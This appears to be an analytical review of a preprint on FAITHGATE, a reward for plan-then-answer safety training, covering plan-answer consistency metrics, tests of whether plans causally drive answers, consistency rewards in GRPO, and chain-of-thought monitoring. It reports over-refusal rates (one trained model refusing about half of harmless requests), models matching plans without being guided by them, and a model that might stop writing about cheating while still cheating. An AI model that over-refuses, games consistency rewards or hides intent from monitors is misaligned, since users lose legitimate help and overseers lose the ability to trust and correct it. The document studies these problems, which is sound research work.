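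These results suggest that two controls are missing for the plan scores. The FAITHGATE reward includes a term for good format, and training a model on that term alone would show how much of the improvement it can produce, including any indirect effect on the answers. Jampani and colleagues also trained only Qwen models, so repeating the experiment on another family would show whether the result is specific to Qwen. But both of their reward schemes used the same Qwen model and training prompts, so a general tendency of Qwen to improve under any reward can't by itself explain why one scheme did so much better.

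### Good answers without a correct label

The published scores also set a minimum on how often the models behaved well without a correct label. The test has equal numbers of jailbreak, leakage and benign prompts, so the share of good answers is

$$B = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR} + \text{LSR} + \text{ORR}}{3}.$$

This is 0.88 for the weighted sum and 0.954 for FAITHGATE. If malformed plans count as wrong, PAA is the share of all prompts with a correct label. Even if every correctly labelled prompt received a good answer, subtracting PAA leaves $0.88 - 0.58 = 30\%$ of prompts that the weighted-sum model answered well without a correct label. For FAITHGATE, the minimum is $0.954 - 0.722 = 23\%$.

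The share also has a maximum, because it can't exceed the share of prompts without a correct label, which is 42% for the weighted sum and 28% for FAITHGATE. The ranges of 30–42% and 23–28% don't overlap, so such answers were less common with FAITHGATE. If the scoring left out malformed plans, the shares were higher, at 51–63% for the weighted sum and 36–40% for FAITHGATE, but FAITHGATE's was still lower.

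Most of these answers may have followed malformed plans rather than plans with the wrong label. If the scoring counted malformed plans as wrong, only 5% of the weighted-sum model's outputs had a well-formed plan with the wrong label ($0.633 - 0.580$). That share rose to 11% with FAITHGATE, even though its most distinctive penalty targets safe answers that follow such plans. If the scoring excluded malformed plans, the share fell slightly, from 27% to 23%.

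Some of these answers are also not safe shortcuts, because they are helpful replies to benign prompts that followed a broken or mislabelled plan. Of the 270 such answers in the weighted-sum minimum, as many as 267 could be helpful replies to benign prompts, leaving only three refusals, or all 270 could be safe answers to harmful prompts. The averages in the table fit either possibility.

### The table that would settle it

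The averages don't show which plans and answers occurred together. The next table shows two invented sets of results, each with 900 outputs, of which 858 have good answers. If malformed plans count as wrong, both sets match, up to rounding, the PS, PAA and combined answer scores that Jampani and colleagues report for FAITHGATE.

| Plan | Case A: good answers | Case A: bad answers | Case B: good answers | Case B: bad answers |
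|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed, correct label | 608 | 42 | 650 | 0 |
| Well formed, wrong label | 95 | 0 | 65 | 30 |
| Malformed | 155 | 0 | 143 | 12 |

In case A, all of the model's bad answers follow correct labels, so a correct label would be no sign of a good answer. In case B, every correct label comes with a good answer and nearly a third of wrong labels come with a bad one, so a developer who saw a wrong label in the log would have good reason to check the answer.

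A published version of this table should give separate counts for each kind of prompt, since refusing is right for some prompts and wrong for others. For harmful prompts, it should also separate the kinds of wrong label. Calling a leakage request a jailbreak and refusing it is a minor mistake, but a model that calls the request benign and still refuses has acted safely despite its label. Adding the planned action would show whether those refusals were planned.

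*AURA-Eval* (2026) reports something close to this for agents. It grades how far an agent recognised a risk, from no awareness (D0) to predicting the consequences (D3), and gives the rate of unsafe behaviour for each combination of awareness and action. It separates agents that noticed the danger and still acted unsafely from those that went ahead without noticing it, and reports over-refusal in another column. In scenarios with no safe way to carry out the task, most of the improvement in safety appeared only at D2, where the agent assessed the risk, which a single safety rate would not have shown.

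It would also help to report the share of outputs that have a well-formed plan, the correct label, a suitable action and a good answer that matches it. This single number would be the equivalent of the faithful rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for planning specifications.

Jampani and colleagues probably already have the data to count how often each combination of results occurs. Their sample log record lists the kind of prompt, the full plan, separate results for PS, PAA and PAC, and a final verdict such as "safe refusal". Counting the combinations would take a short program and no further training. The records would also show how the scoring treated malformed plans, because the record for a plan that failed to parse would either include a PAA result or omit it.

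## Does a matching plan show that the plan drove the answer?

A high PAC shows that plans and answers usually agree, but not that the plans influenced the answers, because the model could derive both from the prompt. If a user asks for weapon instructions and the model recognises the request as harmful before it writes anything, it will probably both plan to refuse and refuse. The plan and answer would then match even if the model ignored the plan while writing the answer.

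Causal faithfulness is the stronger property that the plan influences the answer. Jampani and colleagues object to safety explanations that have little influence on the answer, but they don't guarantee that their own plans have more, and they report no test of whether they do.

The comparison with a model trained without plans doesn't show that the plan drove the answer either. The FAITHGATE model gave safer answers, but practice at writing threat labels may have made it better at recognising threats, which would improve its answers whether or not it used the plan while answering. If the plan and the answer in the fine-tuning examples always suit the prompt, a model can learn to produce the right answer from either the plan or the prompt.

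### Editing the plan

The direct test is to keep the prompt fixed and replace the model's plan with one that has a different action. The model then writes its answer from the edited plan as it would from its own. The follow rate $F$ is the share of these answers whose type matches the edited action.

Some answers would have had that type without the edit. If every plan is either to answer or to refuse, that share is $1 - \text{PAC}$, and the effect of the edit is

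$$\text{effect} = F - (1 - \text{PAC}).$$

The table gives invented results for two models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Before the edits, both models always planned to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| PAC with the original plans | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmful prompts answered after an edit to "answer" | 6 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
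| Harmless prompts refused after an edit to "refuse" | 8 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Follow rate | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Effect of the edit | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The plan has almost no influence on model A and a great deal on model B, yet their PAC is the same.

A high follow rate is not always desirable. Model B gives harmful answers to most harmful prompts when its plan is wrong, so its safety depends on writing the right plan. A model that followed nearly every edit to "refuse" and few edits to "answer" would be safer, although its plans would control its answers in only one direction. Results should therefore include a separate follow rate for each direction.

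The result can also depend on which parts of the plan are edited. Changing only the action can produce a plan with the threat "jailbreak" and the action "answer", which the model has probably rarely seen together. *LIFT* (2025), a method for training more faithful reasoning, warns that an unnatural or inconsistent step can itself disturb the text that follows. Changing the threat label as well makes the plan coherent, but then the test can't show which field affected the answer. A fuller test would change each field alone and then both together. Another option is to sample several outputs for the same prompt and swap their plans when the plans differ. The model would have written all of those plans itself, but the method works only for prompts where its plans vary between samples.

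Removing text avoids unnatural edits. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and reasoning steps $r_1, \ldots, r_n$, *LIFT* measures how much less probable the answer becomes without step $i$ and everything after it:

$$\log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

When the plan is treated as a single step, a removal test compares the answer's probability with and without it. This test can miss the plan's influence. For example, if the prompt and the plan both favour refusing, the model may still refuse without the plan, even if it normally uses the plan. Editing the plan so that it conflicts with the prompt can reveal this influence.

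*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a method close to a plan with only an action field. During training, each response starts with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a reply. The model learns to predict this token, and the refusal token's probability indicates how confident the model is that it should refuse. Another version has five refusal tokens for different reasons, much like threat labels. According to the paper, training with the tokens influences the model's behaviour in use, but a refusal token doesn't guarantee a refusal. Forcing each token in turn on the same prompts would measure how strongly the token affects the response.

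The equivalent test on the models of Jampani and colleagues would need no further training. Editing one plan for each of the 900 test prompts and generating one new answer from each edited plan would give a first estimate of the follow rate.

### Edits to a chain of thought

Researchers have run this kind of test on longer reasoning for several years. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted that reasoning written before an answer doesn't necessarily cause it. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the reasoning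 from there.

In one question, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population with at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The reasoning clearly influenced the answer in that case.

The table shows four of the eight sets. The first two result columns measure how much the answers changed as the researchers moved the cut or the mistake through the chain. A value of 0 means the answer never changed.

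| Questions | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The model answered 96% of the ARC Easy questions correctly without any reasoning, and its written reasoning had almost no influence on its answers to them. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy. Performance gains are therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning influences answers, which is another reason not to infer causal faithfulness from a lower attack success rate.

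Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its reasoning when it couldn't do the task without reasoning. If plans work the same way, they would matter least for blatant requests and most for borderline ones, so a follow rate measured on one kind of prompt wouldn't apply to the other. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, so a result for a 3B model might not hold for a much larger one.

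They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model benefited merely from having more tokens to process before answering. Accuracy didn't improve. A plan of the same length with meaningless values would be a similar control for plan-then-answer models.

The form of the reasoning can also affect how much it influences the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same two tests to models that split a question into subquestions. Corrupting their reasoning changed their answers much more often than corrupting an ordinary chain of thought did. A four-field plan could have more or less influence than a prose rationale, and comparing PAC with action consistency doesn't show which.

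### Edits to a conclusion

Xiong and colleagues came closer to changing a plan's action by editing the conclusion of a thinking draft. Their consistency rate for each model is an average over several conditions that gave very different results. Some edits only stated that another option was correct, while others gave an argument for that option written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then either answered immediately or wrote an explanation first.

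The table gives the percentage of answers on GPQA that followed the edited conclusion. R1-7B and R1-32B are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Bare statement, immediate answer | Bare statement, explanation first | Argument, immediate answer | Argument, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 76.8 | 23.1 | 39.1 | 19.7 |
| R1-32B | 40.5 | 17.4 | 62.6 | 42.8 |
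| QwQ-32B | 11.7 | 17.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 |

R1-7B followed the bare statement about three times as often when it had to answer immediately. In one QwQ-32B example, the edited draft ended with option B, and the model chose B when it answered immediately but A after writing an explanation. Long answers give a model more opportunity to depart from the plan. A refusal usually begins with the first words of the answer, so the figures for immediate answers may better indicate how a committed plan would work.

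The wording of an edit also mattered. In another test, Xiong and colleagues inserted a step at the beginning, middle or end of a draft. The step relabelled the answer options, for example by moving option A to B. They counted the result as faithful if the model adopted the new labels and changed its conclusion to match, or explicitly rejected them and kept its conclusion. Averaged over the three positions, QwQ-32B was faithful in 40% of GPQA cases when the step read as a continuation, and in 69% when it read as a second thought. A plan-editing test with only one style of edit could therefore be misleading.

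Reinforcement learning can weaken the answer's dependence on the draft. Skywork-OR1, a version of R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, followed the edited conclusions less often than R1-32B. On GPQA, Skywork-OR1 averaged 29.9% and R1-32B averaged 40.8%. On the factual MMLU questions, the averages were 49.6% and 81.8%. Jampani and colleagues used a different reward, so their models may not have changed in this way. But their PAC scores can't rule it out, because a model can become more consistent by getting the plan and the answer right separately.

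### Measuring the flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats reasoning as a path from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$. Unfaithful reasoning takes a shortcut from $P$ to $A$. The paper defines three properties:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
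- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

PAC is closest to measuring sufficiency, since a high PAC means the planned action predicts the type of answer. PAC doesn't measure necessity, which requires an intervention, as the paper points out. Completeness can't hold for a whole answer when the plan has only four fields. The plan for the student's question about PPO and GRPO contains nothing about either method, so the model has to take the subject matter from the prompt. Completeness would make sense only for the decision to answer, refuse or deflect.

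The paper estimates necessity by preventing the model from using the chain while it writes the answer, and measuring how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A second measure uses gradients, which indicate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. The measure is the share of that sensitivity that comes from the chain.

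To check these measures, the researchers used questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, which it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measure also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked DeepSeek as more faithful. A related KL measure became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer. This is a concern for safety training, since a trained model may be almost certain to refuse. The paper describes all its measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

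One of its experiments would adapt well to plans. A small model learned arithmetic from prompts that included a guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the chain of thought, and measured how far each change shifted the answer's probabilities. If $K_C$ is the shift from changing the chain and $K_P$ is the shift from changing the prompt, their score is

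$$\frac{K_C - K_P}{K_C + K_P}.$$

The score is 1 if only the chain affects the answer and −1 if only the prompt does. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the answers came to depend more on the prompt. The equivalent experiment for a committed plan would first change the plan while keeping the prompt fixed, then change the prompt while keeping the plan fixed.

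Influence also doesn't guarantee that the text is useful. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure faithfulness and efficiency separately. A language model first works out which earlier steps logically support each later step and the answer. If $D_2$ is how much the answer depends on the steps that support it, and $D_1$ is how much it depends on other earlier steps, then

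$$\text{answer unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

Inefficiency is the share of all dependence that goes into steps that don't lead to the answer. A model can be faithful but inefficient if it writes down a detour and actually follows it.

To test the first measure, Liu and colleagues gave a model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and forbade it to mention this. Answer unfaithfulness for the larger Qwen3 model rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of maths problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another. When they told the model to avoid redundant reasoning, inefficiency on the first set fell from 35.6% to 17.7%. Neither measure was consistently related to whether the answers were correct.

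These scores depend on the language model that identifies the supporting steps. They also wouldn't distinguish models A and B in the invented example. Every calculation takes the prompt as given, so a direct route from the prompt to the answer doesn't count as unfaithful. If the plan is the only earlier step and it supports the answer, $D_1$ is zero and both models get a perfect score. Treating each field as a separate step would be more informative. It could show whether the threat label affects the answer other than through the action, or whether a field contributes nothing to the answer.

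### Deciding before the plan

A plan could have little influence on the answer because the model has already decided what to do. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, studied early commitment with a single puzzle in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo collected 210 outputs from Qwen3-8B under five sets of instructions, with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The model wrongly recommended walking in 194 outputs (92%), recommended driving in 10, and made no recommendation in 6.

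Extended reasoning helped very little. One typical output discussed the weather and the effort of walking and briefly mentioned where the car might be parked, but didn't address why the car's location mattered.

One set of instructions required a structured answer with an "Action" slot, and every output under it was wrong. Jo suggests that such a slot locks in the decision, but the evidence that the format caused the errors is weak. Adding the format to instructions that gave the model a role raised the number of wrong answers from 36 to 40 out of 40 sampled outputs. Adding it to instructions that also described the user left the number at 37 out of 40. The model got the puzzle wrong so often without the format that the number of wrong answers could rise only slightly.

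Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about hidden states, to look for the decision inside the first model. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 outputs, compared with 4 of 23 readings taken from unrelated text. Its answer was also "walk" for five of the six outputs that went on to recommend driving. These results are preliminary, because the samples are small and the answers depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. When Jo tested the second model on text that included the recommendation itself, it answered correctly for 2 of 16 outputs when the question was open and for 11 of 16 when it had to choose between "walk" and "drive".

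Other work suggests that early decisions aren't limited to this puzzle. Jo describes experiments by Cox and colleagues (2026), who could predict a model's final answer from its hidden states before it began to reason. By altering those states, they reversed the answer in more than half of cases. In their hidden-state study, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a similar early signal for refusals at the end of the user's message. The answer format may also affect how a model's decision forms. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) studied two 8B models. On multiple-choice questions, the signal for the correct letter jumped about midway through the models' internal processing, while the signal for refusing open-ended questions built up gradually.

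In a committed plan, the model must state its decision within the first few words, before it has written any reasoning to base it on. If the decision already exists in the hidden states, the plan could record it accurately without causing the answer. But the plan could still affect the answer if the model relies on the decision once it is written down. Jo didn't edit the text in the action slot, so the puzzle can't distinguish between these possibilities.

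### When agreement is enough

Jampani and colleagues present the plan mainly as a debugging tool, and several of its uses don't require causal faithfulness. For example, when the plan is to refuse but the answer doesn't, the runtime wrapper can replace the answer, whatever caused the mismatch.

Comparing versions of a model doesn't require showing that the plan drove the answer either. In one of the preprint's examples, a new version has a slightly lower attack success rate but labels far more benign prompts "jailbreak". An auditor could reasonably reject that version because the labels are a sign that it is too cautious. For this purpose, the labels only need a stable relationship with the model's behaviour, which the auditor can check on labelled prompts.

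The plan and the answer may stop matching under a new kind of attack. If the plan strongly controls the answer, an attack usually has to change the plan to succeed, and the changed plan then appears in the log. If the prompt instead determines the plan and the answer separately, an attack could change only the answer. The wrapper would catch this if the plan was to refuse and the wrapper recognised the answer as compliance. A developer who searched the log only for suspicious plans would miss it.

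Choosing a repair depends only partly on whether the plan drove the answer. Suppose a model labels harmless prompts "jailbreak" and refuses them, so a developer trains it on similar prompts with correct labels and helpful answers. If the label drives the refusal, learning the correct label should reduce refusals. If it doesn't, the model could learn the label and still refuse. The helpful answers might reduce refusals anyway, but the better label wouldn't be the reason.

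Controlling a model through its plan and using the plan to explain a decision both require the plan to influence the answer. A company might want to override the model's plan with "refuse" for topics it doesn't allow, which works only if the model reliably follows the edit. Before telling a user that the model refused because it detected an attempt to extract hidden text, a developer would need evidence that changing the threat label changes the answer.

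## What happens when consistency is rewarded?

FAITHGATE gives its highest reward only when the plan and the answer are both right, so training pushes the model to make them match. Part of the case for this pressure comes from three studies of multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. When rewards depended mainly on correct answers, accuracy mostly rose, but the models' answers often contradicted their reasoning.

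### Rewarding only the answer

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a maths problem where the model's reasoning arrives at −11 but its final answer is 10. The output earns the full reward because 10 is correct. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a video of someone playing golf. The model's reasoning suggests moving the ball to the tee, but its answer is that the next step is to hit the ball.

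The table adds the results of Huang and colleagues on MathVista and MMVU. All three groups used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning and answer agreed. The figures are percentages before and after training.

| Study | Test | Judge | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MathVista | GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 → 70.4 | 85.2 → 81.3 |
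| Huang and colleagues | MMVU | GPT-4o-mini | 61.3 → 60.8 | 82.3 → 79.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | SEED-Bench-R1 (accuracy on its hardest level) | GPT-4.1 | 31.3 → 46.7 | no figure → 57.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | Average of five benchmarks | Not named | 49.0 → 53.6 | 95.0 → 80.8 |

The consistency figures in the last row are calculated from the published inconsistency rates. Jia and colleagues also report that the share of answers both correct and consistent with the reasoning was 47.3% before training and 47.4% after. Almost all of the accuracy gain therefore came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support.

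The fall was smaller in the study by Huang and colleagues. Human experts read 50 outputs from each test and found 41 consistent on each after training, down from 44 on MathVista and 43 on MMVU. Chen and colleagues' 57.9% means that mismatches were common after training, but they give no rate for the original model, so we can't tell whether training caused the mismatches.

The judges also make mistakes. Jia and colleagues inspected their judge's decisions and found that it sometimes reported a mismatch because the answer options appeared only in the image, which it had no access to. It also misread outputs in which the model changed its answer late. The rates in the table are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing studies.

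Rewarding only answers doesn't always reduce consistency. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school maths problems, accuracy on the five multimodal benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0% and inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. They caution that the two training sets differ in more than whether they include images.

One cause of the mismatches is that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. As Huang and colleagues explain, this makes sound reasoning less likely when a wrong answer follows it, and flawed reasoning more likely when it is followed by a correct answer reached by luck. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, measured how much luck is involved by sampling four continuations from the same piece of reasoning. On maths problems, reward variance averaged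 38.5% of the maximum possible for answers scored as right or wrong.

Their remedy is to sample $M$ answers for each piece of reasoning and judge the reasoning by the average reward. Under their approximation, the noise falls in proportion to $1/M$, whereas sampling more pieces of reasoning with one answer each cannot reduce the noise below a minimum level. The same method could show which committed plans tend to lead to good answers, but it would save less, because the plan is short and the answer usually takes most of the computation.

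### A bonus from a reference model

Chen and colleagues reward consistency directly with a method also called GRPO-CARE. It uses a reference model, a copy of the model in training that changes much more slowly. Every ten training steps, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current model. The bonus then takes three steps:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for one question, and the program keeps those that are at least as accurate as the group's average.
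2. The reference model reads the question and the reasoning from each remaining output. The program records the average probability that the reference model gives to the tokens of the output's answer, up to a maximum of 0.95.
3. The program compares each probability with the average for these outputs. Any output no more than 0.01 below that average gets a bonus worth half its accuracy reward.

If $x$ is the question, $\tau$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer, the probability in step 2 is

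$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i}),$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reference model. All the outputs in a group respond to the same question, so when their answers are the same, any difference in $p$ comes from the reasoning. The comparison fails when the question alone makes the answer obvious. Every output then reaches the maximum of 0.95 and gets the bonus, even if its reasoning is irrelevant.

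Consistency was 82.4% with GRPO-CARE and 57.9% with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy on the hardest level was 53.4%, compared with 46.7%. But GRPO-CARE also removes GRPO's usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Removing that penalty without adding the consistency bonus raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%. About half of the gain in consistency and two thirds of the gain in accuracy therefore came from removing the penalty.

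Chen and colleagues also tried having the reference model write a new answer from the reasoning, and rewarding the output if that answer was correct. This version had the highest consistency, 86.4%, but its accuracy on the hardest level was only 49.4%, so increasing consistency can reduce accuracy.

### Shuffling the options

ACRE, a method from Huang and colleagues, works on multiple-choice questions. After the model writes its reasoning and chooses an option, the program shuffles the options and has the model choose again from the same reasoning. The bonus depends on both choices.

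| First and second choices | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Same option, correct | 1 |
| Different options, one correct | 0.9 |
| Same option, wrong | 0.3 |
| Different options, both wrong | 0 |

Shuffling the options reveals whether the model depends on an option's letter instead of its content. For example, reasoning that ends "the answer is C" becomes misleading once C labels a different option. ACRE therefore trains the model to write reasoning that still leads to the right choice when the letters change.

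Most of the bonus depends on choosing correctly at least once, and only a small part depends on agreement. If the first choice is correct, a different second choice reduces the bonus by only 0.1. Average accuracy was 59.8% on the maths tests, compared with 58.3% for GRPO, and 63.7% on the video tests, compared with 61.5%. Judged consistency was 87.5% on MathVista and 82.8% on MMVU, higher than with GRPO and slightly higher than before reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the second choice increased training time by 24%.

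### Ranking the reasoning

Jia and colleagues use gpt-oss-20b as a judge to rank the reasoning in all the correct outputs for a question, with ties allowed. Each output scores one point for every correct output ranked below it and half a point for every tie. They then divide this total by the number of other correct outputs and subtract the group's average.

If the judge ranks output A first, ties B and C, and puts D last, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each output also gets 1 for its correct answer, so the final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. An incorrect output gets 0.

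The ranking subtracts at most 0.5, so it can't move a correct answer below a wrong one. The gate values printed for FAITHGATE don't guarantee that a safe answer will stay above an unsafe one.

With ranking, accuracy rose to 55.9%, and the share of answers that were both correct and consistent reached 54.7%. Inconsistency fell to about 3%, compared with 19% when the reward covered only answers. When the same judge graded each output separately, only 52.3% of answers were both correct and consistent. Separate grades also varied more when Jia and colleagues repeated the judging, so they are a noisier reward.

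### Rewarding consistency in safety training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a consistency reward to the reasoning that a model writes before responding to a harmful request. GPT-4o grades each output from 0 to 1 on four points:

- The reasoning assesses whether the request is harmful.
- Neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful content.
- The answer agrees with the safety analysis in the reasoning.
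- The answer offers constructive advice as well as a clear refusal.

The reward is the sum of the four grades, weighted equally by default. Sun and colleagues tested the first three grades by removing each in turn and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, StrongReject and WildJailbreak measure how safely the model responds to harmful prompts. BSA combines answer safety with whether the reasoning recognised the risk. Higher scores are better on all three.

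| Version | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | BSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four grades | 99.6 | 98.4 | 78.0 |
| Without consistency | 92.8 | 93.2 | 47.9 |
| Without risk assessment | 93.7 | 89.6 | 52.1 |
| Without the check for harmful content | 78.2 | 66.4 | 46.1 |

Removing the consistency grade lowered BSA by about 30 points, more than removing the risk-assessment grade did. The consistency reward apparently helped the model recognise risks, although none of these tests directly measures whether the reasoning and answer agree.

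SAVeR² adds its rewards together and still works well, so the lack of a gate may not be what held back the weighted-sum baseline that Jampani and colleagues compared with FAITHGATE. But the two experiments used very different models, data and graders, so they can't settle the question.

A consistency reward also doesn't prevent over-refusal, since a model can wrongly judge a request dangerous and consistently refuse it. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests across three tests, but SAVeR² refused 47.7% when trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Sun and colleagues reduced the rate to 22.3% by adding those prompts and rewarding the model for recognising them as harmless and answering helpfully.

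### Do the gains survive human reading?

The evidence for most of these improvements is a language model's judgement. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026) checked several trained models with a blind human audit. It also introduced ROAR, a reward that favours reasoning similar to the model's other attempts at the same problem.

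The idea came from comparing correct attempts at the same maths problems. For each of 126 problems, the comparison used the attempt whose reasoning was most similar to that of the other correct attempts and the one whose reasoning was least similar. A blind reading found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 22% of the most similar and 35% of the least similar.

ROAR measures the similarity of two pieces of reasoning by giving equal weight to their meaning and their shared words:

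$$s(i,j) = 0.5\,s_\text{meaning}(i,j) + 0.5\,s_\text{words}(i,j).$$

An output's bonus is its average similarity to the other outputs in its group, which has six members during training. Outputs with wrong answers get no bonus.

For the audit, Son and colleagues chose 100 problems that all the models had answered correctly and hid which model had written each piece of reasoning. They also had GPT-6.1 Sol apply the same written guidelines. The table gives the percentage of outputs with unresolved errors or inadequate support behind the correct answer.

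| Training | Human reader | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32 | 42 |
| GRPO-CARE | 27 | 37 |
| GRPO with ROAR | 18 | 35 |

ROAR reduced the problem by 14 percentage points according to the human labels, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 26 points if we treat the two sets of labels as independent samples. The 5-point reduction for GRPO-CARE could easily be due to chance. That result doesn't directly test the gains Chen and colleagues reported, because Son and colleagues used their own version of GRPO-CARE to train a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on maths.

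GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the three models in the same order, but its labels showed only half as large a reduction for ROAR. Across outputs from these models and a fourth, its labels matched the human reader's 79% of the time. Many of the disagreements were about whether the model had repaired an earlier mistake. Of the 74 outputs that the human reader considered self-corrected, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 32 as having unresolved problems.

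The gain in accuracy is less certain. ROAR raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 55.5% in the main comparison, but with two other random seeds the differences were +0.1 and −0.9 points. The audited models appear to come from the run with the large gain. ROAR also did better than GRPO in a second audit of 4-billion-parameter models, with problems in 29% of outputs compared with 36%.

The audit also shows why similarity and consistency are imperfect substitutes for good reasoning. In one economics problem, the task was to find the price of barley in a country that trades freely. Son and colleagues compared two outputs, and both gave the correct price of $1. A reward for similarity would have favoured the output whose reasoning was more similar to the other attempts, but that reasoning wrongly had the country exporting barley instead of importing it.

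### Matching without deciding

A model rewarded for giving answers that match its plans can earn more reward by changing its answers to follow the plans, or by changing its plans to predict answers it would have given anyway. In the second case, the plans match the answers without influencing them. Human review of a model's reasoning has a similar limit, because a reader can find bad reasoning behind a correct answer, but even good reasoning may have had no influence on the answer.

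Suppose a model always refuses a certain harmful request, whatever its plan. In a group of eight outputs, five plans name the action "refuse" and three name "answer". A reward of 1 for a match gives the first five outputs an advantage of about +0.8 and the other three about −1.3. Training therefore makes "refuse" more likely in the plan, until all eight plans match. PAC for this prompt rises from 0.625 to 1, but editing the plan would still not change the answer.

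FAITHGATE would push the model in the same direction if the five plans to refuse also had the correct threat label. Those five outputs would get the highest gate value, and the three that contained a refusal after a plan to answer would get a penalty. The plans would become more accurate, which is useful, but the answers would not necessarily depend on them.

Before PAC is rewarded, a high score gives some reason to suspect that the plan and the decision are connected. Afterwards, the reward is another explanation for the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

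The methods for longer reasoning only partly avoid the objection. ACRE makes the model choose again from changed options, with the same reasoning, so a model that recognised the right answer directly from the video could pass without using its reasoning. GRPO-CARE's bonus measures how well the reasoning predicts the answer for the reference model, which may rely on that reasoning more than the model being trained does.

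A developer could instead reward the model for following edited plans. This would directly reward the plan's influence on the response, but it would also train the model to comply with harmful requests whenever the plan was to answer. Rewarding the model only for following edits that change "answer" to "refuse" would avoid this danger, but it could increase over-refusal if the edits included harmless prompts.

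### Should graders see the plan?

By contrast, OpenAI states in its September 2026 document "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" that the automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought.

Graders should arguably not see a model's reasoning, because developers may want to read it for signs of misconduct. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model might stop cheating, or it might only stop writing about it. The second outcome is worse than no penalty, because the cheating continues without the warning. SAVeR² creates this kind of pressure by having GPT-4o penalise harmful content in the reasoning. This check made the model's answers much safer, but it covers reasoning and answers together, so the experiment doesn't show whether grading the reasoning was necessary.

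Hiding the reasoning from the grader also has drawbacks. The multimodal studies show that reasoning and answers can become less consistent with each other when the reward depends mainly on the answer. Training also still affects the hidden reasoning, because GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before a successful answer.

Rewarding a short declared plan is easier to defend than rewarding free reasoning. The model writes the plan only because developers trained it to, so there is no untrained version to preserve. On training prompts, the plan's threat label has a correct value that a program can check without judging whether the text sounds honest. The plan also has only four fields, which leave little room for the unexpected remarks that make free reasoning useful for monitoring.

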